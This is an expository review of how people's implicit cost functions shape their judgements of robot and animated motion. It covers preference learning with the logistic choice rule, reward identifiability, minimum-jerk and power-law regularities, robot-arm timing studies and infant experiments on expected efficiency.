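# The implicit cost functions people apply when judging whether an agent's behaviour looks right

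## What a hidden cost function is and how judgements reveal it

People who watch a robot, an animated character or a software agent soon form an opinion of whether its behaviour looks right, often without being able to say why. Researchers in robotics, computer animation and machine learning describe the standard behind these opinions as an implicit cost function. This is a rule that scores each piece of behaviour, with lower scores for better behaviour, and that would reproduce people's opinions if someone could write it down. The standard matters in practice because developers train agents on people's choices between examples of behaviour, and the agents learn an approximation of whatever those people were responding to.

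*Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2018) introduces its work on how timing changes people's impressions of a robot by contrasting two ways an arm can carry a cup across a table. In one, the arm moves smoothly. In the other, it follows the same path but pauses, restarts, slows down and speeds up again. The cup arrives both times. A viewer who sees a short clip of each and prefers the smooth one could be judging the jolts themselves or the seconds lost to them. The pauses might also suggest that the arm is about to drop the cup, or the smooth motion might look more like a waiter's. Any of these reasons would lead to the same choice, and the viewer may not know which one led to it.

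The judge is the person who watches the behaviour and rates it or chooses between two examples. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions an agent passes through. For the arm, this is the position of every joint at each moment and the command that followed. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory, and a clip usually shows one segment. A cost function gives each trajectory a number, and a reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed (machine-learning papers mostly use rewards). Approval is the judge's verdict that behaviour looks right, or better than an alternative, whatever it achieved. Task success is whether the agent did its job, measured independently of the judge.

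The usual way to write a cost function is as a weighted sum of features:

cost = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of an arm carrying coffee. The features are the arm's distance from a laptop, its height above the table, its distance from a person and how upright the cup stays. The hidden part is the weights, which express how much someone cares about each feature. The claim is that people judge clips as though ranking them by a single number, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C will mostly prefer A to C. This can be tested, and it doesn't require judges to do sums in their heads.

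### Five questions that studies often blur

A researcher could put at least five different questions to someone who has watched the cup clips:

- Does the movement look natural? A cat's movement can, without looking human.
- Does it look human?
- Is its purpose clear? Could a viewer who does not know where the cup is going work it out early?
- Do you prefer it to the other clip?
- Did it succeed, with the cup in the right place and nothing spilled?

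Studies often treat separate qualities of motion as one. *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot handwriting, makes no distinction between natural and human-like motion when it reviews earlier work. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) describes a set of 52,563 preference pairs for animated human figures, in which judges had to pick the candidate that was "most natural, visually pleasing, and free of artifacts". A graceful figure whose feet slide along the floor meets one of these criteria and fails another. A model fitted to the judges' answers therefore combines the criteria, and nobody has measured how much each one contributes.

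Judges who are asked to keep two questions separate may not do so. *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (Kucherenko, Wolfert and colleagues, 2023) reports a series of comparisons between systems that generate gestures for a talking character. In the 2020 round, the organisers told judges to ignore the quality of the motion and rate only how well it suited the speech. Real human motion paired with the wrong speech still came second, ahead of every synthetic system. In 2022, the organisers had judges rate human-likeness from silent clips instead. To measure fit with the speech, judges compared two clips from the same source, one with the motion that belonged to the speech and one with motion taken from elsewhere, so that both looked about equally human. Judges rated some synthetic motion as more human-like than motion-capture recordings of real people, but all of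 the synthetic motion suited the speech far less well than the recordings did. *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026) separates the questions further, using three ratings from silent clips and two from clips with sound, and checks how closely the five correlate.

People also sometimes prefer an attempt that was no more successful than the alternative. In *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues had evaluators at seven universities run two control programs on the same task with a real robot arm, without knowing which program was which. Each evaluator scored both attempts for progress from 0 to 100, then stated a preference and explained it in writing. In 11% of comparisons the preference did not match the scores, either because the scores were equal or because the preferred attempt scored lower. One evaluator, judging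 two attempts that both nearly completed the task, favoured the one with "more decisive motions". Another gave both attempts full marks for taking an object out of a bowl, but preferred the one in which the arm set the object down on the table beside the bowl.

The 11% is only a rough measure of the gap, since the evaluators decided for themselves what a preference meant. It probably also depends on how often the robots failed. Evaluators will usually choose an arm that delivers the cup over one that drops it, but when both deliver it, they have to choose on some other basis. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) uses this as a design rule by assuming that every behaviour offered to users accomplishes the task, so that their choices express their preferences and not the robot's competence.

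### From judgements to a cost

Ratings are the more direct evidence. In the 2022 gesture study, judges rated each clip on a slider from 0 to 100. A researcher can treat a low rating as a high cost and look for the features that predict it. However, two judges who think equally well of a clip may rate it 60 and 80. Kucherenko and colleagues reduced this problem by showing eight clips on a page, all for the same stretch of speech, and always including one motion-capture recording to keep the scale steady.

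Paired choices avoid the scale altogether, because the judge only has to say which clip is better. Getting from choices back to a cost then requires an assumption about how costs produce choices, and almost everyone in the field makes the same one. The logistic choice rule, or Bradley-Terry model, states that

P(judge chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(cost of B − cost of A)).

If the two clips cost the same, the judge is equally likely to choose either. If A's cost is lower by 1, the judge should choose A 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 73% of the time. A difference of 2 raises this to 88%, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95%. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, note that economists and psychologists use the same form as a general model of choice, called the Luce-Shepard rule.

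The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer costs from choices. If 73 of 100 choices favour the smooth clip, its inferred cost is about 1 lower than the other clip's. With many pairs, a computer searches for the weights, or the settings of a neural network, that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences in cost matter, so the scale has no natural zero, and adding 10 to every clip's cost changes nothing. The unit depends on how inconsistent the judges are, so doubling every cost describes a judge with the same tastes who chooses more consistently.

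*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that noisy choices of this kind carry more information than perfectly consistent ones. If a judge always picks the smooth clip, we learn only that it has the lower cost, but if the judge picks it 73% of the time, we can also work out how much lower. The result holds only if the errors follow the logistic rule, and real errors do not quite do so, because people misclick or look away even when the difference is obvious. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore assumes that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. With that allowance, a cost difference of 2 predicts that the judge will pick the lower-cost clip 84% of the time instead of 88%, and the prediction never exceeds 95%, however large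 the difference.

Pooling many judges can also hide disagreement between them. If 73% of judgements favour the smooth clip, every judge may lean mildly towards it, or 73 out of 100 judges may firmly want smoothness while the other 27 firmly want something else. The formula returns the same cost difference in both cases, but in the second it does not describe any individual judge. This matters less when judges agree more. In *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions*, ten judges answered the same 312 questions, and pairs of judges agreed about 90% of the time. This high agreement probably reflects, in part, a guide the judges had studied that listed the defects to reject.

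### When choices cannot settle the cost

Even perfect agreement would leave a harder problem. Suppose two features might matter to the judge of the cup clips: jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes and so a measure of how jolting the movement is, and duration. In arbitrary units the smooth clip has a jerk of 1 and a duration of 4, and the halting clip has a jerk of 3 and a duration of 6. One judge counts only jerk. Another counts only duration, and a third gives each a weight of one half. The logistic rule predicts the following shares of choices for the smooth clip:

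| Pair of clips | Counts only jerk | Counts only duration | Counts both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth and short against halting and long | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Smooth and long against halting and short | 88% | 12% | 50% |

If the smoother clip is always also the shorter one, as in the top row, the three judges make the same choices, and more pairs like these would not help tell them apart. This is the identification problem, where different cost functions fit the same choices equally well. A single pair in which the smoother clip is longer, as in the bottom row, is enough to distinguish the judges.

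Skalse and colleagues worked out how much about the reward function would stay undetermined even with unlimited data. If judges follow the logistic rule and compare segments of every possible kind, their choices determine the reward function except for the value of events that cannot happen. If they compare only whole trajectories, more is left undetermined, because reward can move from one moment to another without changing which trajectory scores higher. Real studies have far less data than either case assumes, with a limited number of clips drawn from whatever the agent happened to do.

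*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows that a reward fitted to preferences can predict them well and still produce the wrong behaviour. In one simulation, a robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. The spoon approached from the front in nearly all the examples, so moving closer to the mouth went together with moving further in that direction. The fitted reward was higher for the better trajectory in 97.6% of new pairs, but it relied on direction. A robot trained on it moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. A computer had generated the preferences from a known reward, so the error came from examples that rarely separated direction from closeness, not from careless or inconsistent people.

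To separate two candidate costs, a pair of clips has to vary one feature while holding the other constant, or change the two in opposite directions. This is difficult with physical movement because features are often linked. An arm that halts along the way can arrive on time only if it moves faster between stops, so clips that differ in jerk but not duration also differ in top speed, and more pairs are needed to test the effect of speed. Sometimes no robot movement can separate the two costs. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a case in which a laptop and a cup stood in the same area, and none of the models could learn from people's corrections to the arm that the laptop was the object to respond to. It proposes letting people change the scene as well, since moving one object away from the other provides the missing contrast.

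A robot can also look for informative pairs itself. In the method of Merker and colleagues, the robot works out which features are still unclear from earlier lessons, shows the person two trajectories that differ in those features, and tells them what to attend to. In simulation, choosing questions this way improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a user study, both the choice of questions and the explanations helped. The method is useful for training a robot but less so for finding out what people care about unprompted, because a judge who has just been told to attend to distance from the person may give distance more weight than before.

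### Why the judge's criterion matters

Preference learning, the method that Christiano and colleagues scaled up, turns these judgements into a training procedure. The system cuts pairs of clips from an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long in their experiments, and a person picks the better clip of each pair. A reward model, which is a neural network fitted to those choices with the logistic rule, learns to score behaviour. The agent then trains to raise its score, its new behaviour supplies new clips, and the cycle repeats. With 900 choices, collected in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward. The person's criterion is the agent's only description of the task, and it reaches the agent only through the reward model. If people choose clips for their smoothness but the reward model scores those clips highly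 for being short, the agent will learn to hurry. The scoring formula also assumes that people respond to the partial return (the sum of rewards within a clip), whereas Knox and colleagues argue for regret, or how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best available.

There are five main views of what the judge of the cup clips is measuring:

- People approve of movement that follows the regularities of the human body, and the halting arm breaks them.
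- People approve of efficient pursuit of a goal, and the pauses waste time and effort.
- People approve of behaviour whose purpose is easy to read, and an arm that keeps stopping leaves its purpose in doubt.
- People compare behaviour with examples they have learned, and the smooth clip is closer to the deliveries they have seen before.
- The question and the setting create the criterion, so that a judge asked which arm is more careful might apply a different cost from one asked which arm looks better.

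## The view that people approve of movement that follows the regularities of the human body

On this view, the halting arm looks wrong because nobody carries a cup that way. The view holds that people's movements follow a few regularities precise enough to write as equations, and that people's vision is tuned to the same regularities. A viewer would then notice when an arm breaks these regularities, even without knowing the equations, which would explain why so many judges cannot say what bothered them.

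The psychologist Gunnar Johansson showed in 1973 that people can recognise human activity from movement alone. He attached small lights to actors' joints and filmed them so that only about a dozen moving dots were visible, which is known as a point-light display. Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007) recount in *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions* that adults had a vivid impression of a person walking, dancing or cycling, and that recognition took only about 200 milliseconds. Nobody recognised anything in a single still frame. Judging whether a body moves well is a separate task from recognising it, and to study that judgement, researchers need a description of normal movement from which they can deviate by measured amounts.

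### The regularities of human movement

When someone reaches for a cup, the hand speeds up steadily and then slows down steadily, so a graph of its speed looks like a bell. In 1985 Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan proposed the minimum-jerk principle to explain this. Of all the ways to cover the distance in a given time, the hand takes the one with the lowest value of

C = ∫ (d³x/dt³)² dt,

where x is the hand's position and the integral runs over the whole movement. The cheapest movement is a fifth-degree polynomial in time, which has six coefficients. The hand's position at the start and end, together with zero speed and zero acceleration at both, determines all six. The solution is

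x = x₀ + D(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵),

where x₀ is the starting position, D is the distance and s is the fraction of the time that has elapsed. The speed is then 30s²(1 − s)² times the mean speed. It is zero at both ends and peaks halfway, at 1.875 times the mean. A reach of 30 cm in 0.6 seconds has a mean speed of 0.5 m/s and peaks at about 0.94 m/s. People come close to this. *Theoretical Evidence Supporting Harmonic Reaching Trajectories* (2020) gives a ratio of 1.805 for human reaches.

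The principle determines the shape of a movement but not how long it should take. The lowest possible cost of a movement over distance D in time T is 720D²/T⁵. Doubling the duration therefore divides the cost by 32, and no finite duration minimises it. A complete cost function needs a second term that penalises longer durations.

A second regularity concerns curved paths, where people slow down in the bends. The two-thirds power law states that

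v = K × κ^(−1/3),

where v is the speed along the path, κ is the curvature and K is a constant. The name comes from an equivalent version that uses angular speed, in which the exponent is 2/3. In a bend eight times as tight, the hand moves at half the speed. If someone traces an ellipse three times as long as it is wide, the hand travels three times as fast along the flat sides as around the ends. *Biological kinematics*, a review of the law, credits Binet and Courtier with noticing the slowing almost a century before Lacquaniti and colleagues wrote down the formula. It lists drawing, walking, tongue movements and the eye's pursuit of a moving target among the movements that follow it. The two regularities overlap, because a hand that minimises jerk along a curved path also slows in the bends, in nearly the same way.

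Nobody has established that the nervous system minimises jerk. The minimum-jerk principle ignores the arm's weight and muscles, which rival principles try to take into account. Under the minimum-torque-change principle, the nervous system minimises changes in the turning forces at the joints. *Optimality Principles in Human Point-to-Manifold Reaching Accounting for Muscle Dynamics* reports the argument that this would limit wear and tear on muscles and bones. The minimum-endpoint-variance principle is based on the fact that stronger commands to the muscles are also noisier. The hand reaches its target most reliably if it avoids sudden bursts of force, and this too produces smooth movement with a bell-shaped speed profile.

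Researchers can also record movements and infer the cost that best explains them, much as a reward model is fitted to people's choices. This method is called inverse optimal control. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) used it in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* to argue that people minimise a mixture of costs. They point out that most of the single costs proposed earlier had also agreed with experimental data. Mixing does not always help much. In *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, a mixed cost predicted hand paths with an average error of 5.5 cm, against 6.2 cm for a cost based only on the geometry of the movement, and the difference was not statistically significant. The average error was 11.4 cm for a cost based on forces and 15.5 cm for one based on energy.

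This dispute matters less than it might seem for predicting which movements people approve of. Viewers see the movement but not the forces behind it, and several of the rival principles predict much the same bell-shaped speed curve. People judging by any of these principles would usually approve of the same movements.

### How sensitive viewers are to departures

Viviani and Stucchi (1992), in *Biological Movements Look Uniform*, found that people misjudge speed in a way that matches the power law. A dot travelling along a curved path seemed to viewers to move at a steady speed only when it slowed in the bends as a drawing hand would, although its speed then varied by more than 200%. A dot that moved at constant speed looked strongly uneven, and the illusion persisted even after viewers were shown true constant speed. Desperati and Stucchi (1995), in *Visual tuning to kinematics of biological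 motion*, compared viewers who followed the dot with viewers who kept their gaze fixed, and found that the illusion hardly depended on eye movements. The viewers believed they were reporting constant speed while they applied a human standard of steadiness, as we would expect if the criterion is implicit.

In *Reduced sensitivity to minimum-jerk biological motion in autism spectrum conditions* (2009), Cook, Saygin and colleagues showed participants pairs of animations of a hand moving up and down and asked which looked less natural. Each animation blended minimum-jerk motion with constant-speed motion. One animation in each pair was always 85% minimum jerk. The other started at 5%, and its minimum-jerk share rose after three correct answers in a row and fell after any mistake, so it settled near the level at which the participant was right 79% of the time. For the 16 non-autistic participants,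 constant speed made up about 30% of the blend at that level. When the animations showed a falling tennis ball, with gravity's acceleration in place of minimum jerk, constant speed had to make up about 48%.

The hand also swung back and forth, while the ball crossed the screen once. But 16 autistic participants saw the same animations, and their thresholds were about 40% for both the hand and the ball. So non-autistic viewers found the hand easier to fault partly because of something about them, not just the animations.

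People are much more lenient about most moving things outside simplified laboratory displays. In *Perceiving Natural Speed in Natural Movies* (Kobayashi and Motoyoshi, 2019), ten viewers adjusted the playing speed of 22 short films to find the fastest and slowest versions that still looked natural. For most scenes they tolerated speeds that were wrong by as much as a factor of two, but they were significantly stricter about scenes with human bodies or falling objects. Kobayashi and Motoyoshi suggest that viewers can find other explanations for the wrong speed in the remaining scenes. For example, a fountain at the wrong speed could be a thicker liquid, and trees swaying too fast could be in a stronger wind.

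### Gravity as part of the criterion

Viewers are strict about how objects fall, which suggests that their criterion covers more than the body. Yokosaka, Ujitoko and Kawabe (2024), in *Computational account for the naturalness perception of others’ jumping motion*, tested this with jumps, which involve both body movement and falling. They took point-light recordings of people jumping and changed the height and duration separately, in 81 combinations ranging from half to double the original. They asked 32 people how natural the speed of each jump looked.

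Under Earth's gravity, a jump's height grows with the square of its time in the air, so a jump twice as high lasts about 1.4 times as long. Viewers rated jumps that followed this rule highly, even when the height and duration were far from those of the recorded jump. Jumps looked less natural the further they departed from the rule, and the size of the departure correlated at −0.90 with the average rating.

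However, viewers judged errors of the same size differently. A jump of double the height in half the time implies gravity eight times as strong as Earth's, and a jump of half the height in double the time implies gravity one-eighth as strong. Viewers rated the first jump lower. Yokosaka and colleagues reproduced this difference by assuming that viewers notice the speed at take-off, predict how it should change, and respond to the mismatch. This model fitted the ratings best when the assumed gravity was close to Earth's. A simpler rule, in which viewers only check how long the jumper stays in the air, fits equally well, because errors in speed and in time aloft always grew together in these jumps.

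People's judgments of whether motion looks natural can also depend on both gravity and their own actions. La Scaleia, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2020), in *Visuomotor Interactions and Perceptual Judgments in Virtual Reality*, had 16 people try to hit a virtual ball that rolled down a slope and fell off the end, then say whether its motion had looked natural. The researchers set gravity separately for the slope and the fall. People called the motion natural most often when both matched Earth's gravity, whether or not they could see the ball during its fall. Their answers also depended on how well they had hit the ball.

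People's expectations about motion do not always match physics. Yokosaka and colleagues cite experiments in which viewers found it more natural for larger objects to fall faster. The criterion is therefore better described as expected motion than as physically possible motion, and the regularities of the human body are part of what people expect.

### A robot arm that pauses

In the experiments behind the cup example, Zhou and colleagues tested this view on a robot arm with six joints. The arm always carried a cup along the same path, from a table to a point where a person could take it. They varied only the timing, using two overall speeds and five patterns of speed change, each with and without a pause. To avoid suggesting answers, they first asked 61 people open questions about some of the 20 timings. People described the arm with words such as smooth, mechanical, careful and hesitant.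 The researchers turned these descriptions into five seven-point scales: naturalness, competence, confidence, disposition (from very negative to very positive) and the apparent weight of the object.

In the next experiment, 40 people rated slow and fast timings, each with and without a pause. The table shows how each change affected the ratings. The F value is the ratio of the variation a change produces to the unexplained variation, so a value near 1 means little or no detectable effect.

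| Rating | Effect of pausing | Effect of moving faster |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Lower (F = 68.0) | No significant effect (F = 1.9) |
| Competence | Lower (F = 65.8) | No significant effect |
| Confidence | Lower (F = 45.6) | Higher (F = 10.8) |
| Disposition | More negative (F = 24.1) | No significant effect |
| Weight of object | No significant effect | Lighter (F = 20.0) |

The arm that paused took the same total time as the arm that did not, so lost time cannot explain why people rated the pausing arm lower. It could have explained the preference for the smoother clip when that clip was also shorter. Overall speed had only a small effect on naturalness, which also suggests that lost time was not the reason. However, Zhou and colleagues tried only two speeds, and a much faster or slower arm might have looked strange.

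Another 40 people rated timings in which the arm changed speed once or twice without stopping. Combining the two experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that the movement looked less natural the more often the arm changed speed. An arm that started fast and then slowed looked more natural than one that followed any other pattern, including starting slowly and speeding up. Participants often said that the arm was changing speed to hand the object over more smoothly.

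Jerk alone does not easily explain this preference. A movement played backwards has the same total squared jerk, so a jerk cost cannot favour slowing down over the mirror-image speeding up. Keenan and Dessing (2025), in *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, found a similar asymmetry in people's performance. In virtual reality, 24 people took a small peg from a robot arm that moved with minimum jerk, constant speed, constant acceleration or a two-phase pattern. Smooth motion helped them, but the benefit seemed to come from the final slowing before they took the peg rather than from human-like motion in general. A person about to take a cup has a practical reason to prefer an arm that slows down near the end.

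Zhou and colleagues nevertheless built their model of naturalness on jerk:

cost = k × duration + sum of squared jerks.

The researchers assumed that a viewer expects low-cost timings to be more likely and infers the weight k from the timing they see. The model's predictions correlated at 0.90 with the average naturalness ratings across eight timings. That figure needs some caution because the researchers chose the model's three settings to maximize the correlation on those same eight timings. When they repeated the procedure on random ratings, the average correlation was 0.29, so the model's flexibility alone is unlikely to explain the result. They did not test the model on new timings, paths or robots.

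The formula as printed also has a problem, because k multiplies only the duration. The jerk term is therefore the same for every value of k and cancels out when the viewer compares those values. The inference would then depend only on duration, which pausing did not change. The reported fit is easier to understand if the weight that varied was on jerk.

A pause could also lower the ratings because it looks like human hesitation rather than inhuman movement, since people pause when they are unsure too. Participants commented that the pausing arm seemed to be "planning", as though it were uncertain or trying to locate something. Zhou and colleagues used this idea to model how viewers judge a robot's confidence. Their model treats viewers as assuming that an unsure robot slows down to get a better look, and its predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's ratings.

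If so, a pause might do no harm at a point where thinking is appropriate. Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025), in *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, had a robot arm move a piece in a board game that involves bluffing. Ten people rated the arm as more intelligent when it stopped for 2 seconds before lifting the piece than when it stopped for 0.2 seconds. The difference was not significant when the same people watched on video, and with so few people and so many comparisons, the first result could be chance. Still, it is the opposite of what a simple penalty on stopping would predict.

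### Whether judges consult their own bodies

If people's visual perception matches the regularities of human movement, one possible reason is that viewers draw on their own motor system, the parts of the brain and body that produce movement. *Biological Geometry Perception* describes this as a widely accepted account of how people recognise biological motion, and reports that people's ability to tell ellipses apart by eye is related to their own movement preferences. *Role of path information in visual perception of joint stiffness* cites brain-imaging work in which motion that obeyed the power law produced stronger responses than motion that did not, especially in motor areas. Alternatively, viewers may have learned what movement usually looks like, or a bias towards these regularities may be built into the visual system.

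People who move differently offer a way to test the motor account. In *Atypical basic movement kinematics in autism spectrum conditions*, Cook, Blakemore and Press (2013) recorded 14 autistic and 15 non-autistic adults swinging an arm from side to side. The autistic group's movements were jerkier, with an average jerk of 0.026 mm/ms³ compared with 0.015 in the other group. Most of the autistic participants also watched animations of a hand and said whether each looked natural. Those whose own movements were more atypical were more inclined to call the hand unnatural, even when it moved largely with minimum jerk (a correlation of 0.61). There was no such relationship for a falling ball.

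This result is what the motor account predicts, but it rests on 11 usable sets of answers, and the comparison group did not do the viewing task. Cook, Blakemore and Press also describe two ways it could arise. The motor system might take part directly in perception. In support, they cite experiments in which disrupting a movement-planning area of the brain with magnetic stimulation made people less sensitive to the motion of whole bodies. Alternatively, infants, who spend much of their time watching their own limbs, might learn from them what movement looks like. In that case, the judge's body shapes the criterion early in life but plays no part in the judgement itself.

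Méary and colleagues showed four-day-old babies two screens, each with a single moving dot. One dot obeyed the two-thirds law. The other followed the same path at the wrong speeds, for example going round a circle while speeding up and slowing down as if it were on an ellipse. The 51 babies in the final sample looked at the dot that obeyed the law for 20.5 seconds on average and at the other for 26.1 seconds. The effect was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in looking times. Méary and colleagues think the simpler explanation is a built-in property of the brain's motion-sensitive areas, because a dot hardly resembles a person and newborns have little experience of moving, but they leave the question open.

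*Implied Dynamics Biases the Visual Perception of Velocity* (La Scaleia, Zago and colleagues, 2014) also weakens the motor account. Viewers adjusted a swinging dot until its speed looked constant. When the path suggested a pendulum or a weight on a spring, they chose motion close to that of a real pendulum, which slows towards each end of its swing. When the path fitted neither, the bias disappeared. A pendulum has no limbs, so viewers seem to discount changes of speed that any familiar natural cause would produce.

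Experiments with ellipses cannot distinguish the two accounts, because a weight on a spring that is free to move in two directions also traces an ellipse, and its speed obeys the two-thirds law exactly. Irregular curves favour the motor account, because Viviani and Stucchi found the same illusion with them and no simple spring or pendulum would produce that motion. Overall, the evidence fits a general sensitivity to natural motion that is present in some form from birth and becomes sharper for human bodies through moving, watching or both. If moving contributes much, people who move differently should disagree about which robots look right, but none of these studies tested that.

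### Noticing unnatural motion and minding it

Most of this evidence shows that people can detect unnatural motion, but not that they disapprove of it. The participants in the threshold experiment had to choose the less natural of two hands even if both seemed acceptable. The newborns looked longer at the dot that moved unnaturally, which could mean surprise, interest or difficulty following it.

There are reasons to expect people to approve of human-like movement. *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* cites earlier findings that people consider robots with natural, human-like motion more predictable, more trustworthy and easier to work with. In *DreamControl* (2025), 40 people compared videos of two humanoid controllers and mostly picked the one with less jerk as more human-like, but they were not asked which they preferred.

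Experiments in which people work with a robot have produced weaker results. In *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving*, Schulz, Holthaus and colleagues (2020) had 38 people help a wheeled robot clear cups from a house. On some trips the robot changed speed abruptly, as is standard for robots, and on others it sped up and slowed down gradually, like an animated character. Average ratings out of 5 for the standard and smoother motion were 3.59 and 3.71 for likeability, 3.57 and 3.51 for perceived intelligence, and 3.93 and 3.98 for perceived safety. None of the differences was significant. Participants had been told that the study was about handing over objects, so few of them had reason to watch the robot's acceleration.

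*Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* (Calvert, Tran and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways for a robot arm to hand over an object. Three were versions of minimum jerk, and the fourth was based on the elliptical path that fits human handovers more closely. The 32 participants rated all four about equally natural, between 5.25 and 5.38 out of 7, and found no difference in comfort or trust. Many said they could not tell the movements apart. All four took four seconds because the arm could not move faster, while a handover between people takes about 1.2 seconds. Participants still rated the motion between 5.97 and 6.31 out of 7 for comfort, so a large departure from human timing did not stop them from approving of it.

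These results are compatible with the finding about the arm that paused, since a complete stop is far easier to see than a slightly different curve, and Zhou and colleagues had asked people to watch how the arm moved. Together, the findings suggest a cost that is nearly flat around ordinary smooth motion and rises steeply once something goes visibly wrong. A minimum-jerk cost, by contrast, penalises every departure from the ideal curve, including the many that a person busy taking a cup would never notice.

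## The view that people approve of efficient pursuit of a goal

Someone taking a cup from a robot would probably notice if the arm carried it around the far side of the table for no reason, though they may not notice exactly how the arm's speed changes. On the efficiency view, judges respond to this kind of waste. They assume the agent has a goal and have a rough idea of how much time and effort each way of reaching it would take. The agent's behaviour looks right to them when it uses no more than it has to. The halting arm looks wrong because its stops take time and effort without bringing the cup any closer.

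An agent can be efficient without moving like a person. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes an experiment that compared how strongly infants expect each. The infants, aged six to eight months, watched someone reach for an object. In one version, the person first moved other objects that did not need moving. In the other, the arm snaked around an obstacle in a way that no real arm could. The infants looked longer at the version with the unnecessary moves. Psychologists treat longer looking as a sign that something was unexpected, so the infants seem to have expected efficiency more strongly than realistic arm movement, though at that age they may not know much about what arms can do.

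### What infants expect

Much of the research on this expectation follows an experiment that György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues published in 1995. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, describes the design. Infants watched an animation in which one ball repeatedly jumped over an obstacle to reach another ball. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the obstacle. The ball then either made the same jump or went straight to the other ball. The infants looked longer at the old jump, even though the straight path was new and a simple interest in novelty would have drawn them to it. For a second group, the obstacle had stood behind the moving ball from the start, so the jump had never served a purpose. These infants did not look longer at the old jump. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) report the main result for infants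 aged 6 to 12 months.

Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, call the underlying rule the principle of rational action. An observer accepts an outcome as the goal of an action only if the action seems the most justifiable way to reach it in the circumstances. Infants could apply this rule without understanding beliefs or desires, because it refers only to the movement, the obstacles and the result.

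Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accepted the result but thought that explaining it by rationality claimed too much. In their view, infants need only see that the ball has a goal and expect it to adjust its movements when conditions change, so taking the shortest path shows motor competence rather than reasoning. The dispute matters less for predicting what people think of robots than it did to the psychologists, because on both accounts the viewer expects an agent to drop a movement it no longer needs. The Premacks also asked how infants would interpret a ball that jumped higher than necessary or turned somersaults on the way, and noted that no theory predicted the answer.

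Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tested whether infants expect agents to jump no higher than necessary. The infants in the 1995 experiment might have known only that agents go straight when nothing blocks them, not that some detours are less efficient than others, so Liu and Spelke kept a barrier in place throughout. Twenty infants watched a ball clear tall barriers and then face a very low one, where it either made a low jump or repeated the highest jump they had seen. The infants looked at the high jump for 16.24 seconds on average and at the low jump for 11.35 seconds, although the high jump was the familiar one. In a further experiment, infants expected efficient jumps even from an agent that had previously jumped with nothing in its way, so they apparently had a general expectation about agents and had not just learned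 this one's habits.

### Effort as evidence of value

An observer who expects agents to avoid unnecessary costs can also infer that an agent wants a result if it accepts a high cost to get it. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants make this inference. An animated character jumped a low barrier to reach one companion but turned back at a medium barrier. To reach a second companion, it jumped the medium barrier and turned back at a high one. It reached both equally often, and only the effort differed. The character then stood between the two companions on flat ground and approached one of them.

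If the infants had concluded that the character preferred the companion it had worked harder to reach, they should have found the other choice surprising. The experiment had three versions, and in each of them the infants looked longer at that choice:

| Obstacle | Infants | Character chose the companion it had worked less for | Character chose the companion it had worked harder for |
|---|---|---|---|
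| Barriers of different heights | 24 | 28.41 s | 21.79 s |
| Ramps of different steepness | 24 | 30.94 s | 27.05 s |
| Gaps of different widths | 32 | 23.05 s | 17.47 s |

The experiments used different obstacles because a higher barrier also requires a longer and faster jump. The ramps controlled for distance and speed, and the gaps controlled for height. No single visible feature accounts for all three results, which suggests that the infants were tracking something like effort. However, looking times varied a great deal between infants, with a standard deviation of about 14 seconds, while the average difference across the experiments was about 5 seconds.

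### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this reasoning into a model that makes numerical predictions. Planning starts with a goal and finds the cheapest actions that reach it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and finds the goal that would make sense of them. (Robotics researchers use the same assumption to work out which goal a robot's motion will suggest to a viewer.)

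In the model, an agent moves around a grid. A step up, down, left or right costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2, and standing still also costs 1, so an agent cannot save anything by waiting. The costs stop when it reaches its goal. The agent usually takes the best action but sometimes makes mistakes:

P(action) ∝ e^(β × value of action).

The value of an action is the negative of the total cost the agent can expect if it takes that action, and β describes how reliably it picks the best one. When β is 0, it moves at random. This is the logistic rule that reward models apply to judges choosing between clips, except that here the judge applies it to the agent. The observer then uses Bayes' rule:

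P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

A goal becomes more likely if it was plausible to begin with and if an agent pursuing it would probably have acted this way.

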